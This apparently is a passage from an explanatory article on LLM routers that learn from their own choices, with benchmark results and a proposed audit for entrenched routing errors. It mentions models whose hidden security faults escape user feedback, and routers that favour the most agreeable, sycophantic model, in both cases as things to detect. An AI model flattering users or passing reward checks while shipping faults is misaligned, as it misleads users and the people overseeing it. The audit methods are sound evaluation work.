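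The argument is sound for failures that users notice. A programmer who keeps getting questions instead of code will probably complain, although Cursor says it caught this problem through monitoring. But the argument assumes that the reward is right, which is the point in dispute. Users are also much less likely to expose a hidden security fault. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but if such a fault took a month to come to light, Cursor could release more than 140 versions in that time at one every five hours.

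### Routers that keep learning

The router in *OrcaRouter* first trains on prompts that every model answered, which gives it better data than its own choices would. An operator can then freeze the router or let it keep learning from the models it picks, with a bonus for models whose performance is uncertain.

On RouterArena, a public benchmark, sending every question to DeepSeek-chat scored 70.3. Four versions of the router that learned only from their own choices scored between 69.8 and 70.7, and one of them ended up using about two of the ten models. A version that had seen every model's answers to the test questions scored 74.1, but no real router could have that advantage. The version submitted to the leaderboard scored 72.1, but the developers turned off its learning for the test, so the result doesn't show whether learning during use would have helped.

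Models also change after a router has evaluated them. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a router that gradually gives old results less weight and becomes more likely to retry a model the longer it goes unused. It gives each new model 20 trials before evaluating it. In simulations, a good and cheap new model gained a lasting share of traffic within about 142 requests, and the experimentation took up about 1% of traffic.

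The router was slower to return to a model after a temporary drop in its quality. When the simulation lowered Mistral-Large's quality, the router cut the model's share of requests from 71% to 50% at a medium budget. After the quality was restored, the share had risen only to 54% by the end of the test, 608 requests later. The router received an accurate score for every answer, which no live product has.

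Grading every answer is expensive, so in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) had a router select for grading the past answers that would reduce its uncertainty most. The table shows the total quality lost over 60,000 requests, compared with always choosing the best of six models.

| Requests graded | Only the chosen model's answer: latest request | Only the chosen model's answer: most informative past request | All six models' answers: most informative past request |
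|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,790 | 3,583 | 673 |
| 5,000 | 3,021 | 2,296 | 214 |
| 20,000 | 2,091 | 1,568 | 74 |

Choosing carefully what to grade reduced the loss by up to about a quarter. Grading all six models' answers reduced it much more. Doing so for 1,000 requests takes 6,000 grades, but it left less than half as much loss as 20,000 grades of single answers. Part of the advantage is that a router with all six answers doesn't have to experiment on users.

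### An audit for entrenchment

An operator could find out whether its router is stuck by collecting five kinds of evidence that an ordinary log lacks.

| Evidence | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The probability of every choice, recorded when the router makes it | Models that no longer get a real chance |
| A random holdout: a small share of requests that the router doesn't control | Models that do better than the router's estimates |
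| Blind grading by experts, separated by difficulty | Hard requests that go to the weaker model |
| Outcomes weeks or months later | Faults that users missed at first |
| A sycophancy test of each route | Topics that go to the most agreeable model |

The holdout should stay out of the training data so that it provides the same independent check on each new version of the router. If the router is entrenching an error, a model will do well in the holdout while the router's estimate of it stays low and its share of requests stays small. If the estimate moves up towards the holdout result from one version to the next, the router is correcting the error.

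To show that the loop is the cause, the operator could train one copy of the router on its own choices and another on the same number of randomly routed requests, then compare them on the holdout. The two copies need separate logs, because in an ordinary A/B test both versions may later learn from the combined data, which would hide the difference.

The operator can get expert grades without showing any user a worse answer by running a second model in the background on the same request and giving experts both answers without the models' names. Using the same requests for both models also means experts have fewer answers to grade. To detect a five-percentage-point difference in accuracy with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the operator would need about 1,600 graded answers from each model if the models answered different requests. If both answer the same requests, and exactly one is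 right on 20% of them, about 620 requests are enough. The experts should judge difficulty from the request alone, because the router's estimate of difficulty may be one of the errors under investigation.

A grading model can extend the experts' work if the operator checks it. In *RouterWorld*, six annotators with PhD-level training graded 150 answers without seeing the automatic verdicts, and the grading model's verdict matched their majority 92% of the time. A sample of that size can't show whether the grader favours one model, so the operator needs a separate sample of answers from each model.

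Background answers can't provide later outcomes, because no user acted on them. To measure those outcomes, the operator has to follow up on the randomly routed requests, for example by checking after three months whether code has needed a security fix, or by asking users whether the advice turned out to be right. Some users won't reply, and those who discovered a mistake may be more likely to answer than those who never did.

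The sycophancy test should send its messages through the router, since a router that sorts by topic can be more sycophantic than any of its models is on average. Each message needs a version where the user is right and one where the user is wrong, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would pass. The operator can then compare the router's sycophancy rate on each topic with the rate under random routing.

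### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can't see the probabilities or the training data, but they can send a router the same set of questions every month and grade the answers. Some routers also report which model they chose. Each question needs several wordings, because small changes in wording can change the choice. *OrcaRouter* picked a different model for 16.7% of paraphrased prompts. A rule that settled near-ties by the models' average records reduced this to 2.4%, but also slightly lowered the score.

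Researchers can also send the questions directly to each model and compare the router with a random mix of models that costs the same. The best time to start is when a new model joins the pool. If the new model is more accurate on some kind of question and the router still doesn't send it those questions months later, the router may be reinforcing its own error, or the operator may be saving money. If the new model is also cheaper and faster, cost and speed can't explain the router's choices.

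Researchers could test whether a router treats people differently based on their history by giving one account a record of frequent corrections and another a record of accepting everything, then asking the same hard questions from both. They could run the sycophancy test the same way, although any difference in the answers might come from the model's memory of the user rather than the router.

None of these tests can establish why a router underuses a model. The router may have learned this from its own past choices, or the operator may have set a rule by hand or not retrained the router since the new model arrived. Outsiders would need the operator's training records to tell which explanation is correct.
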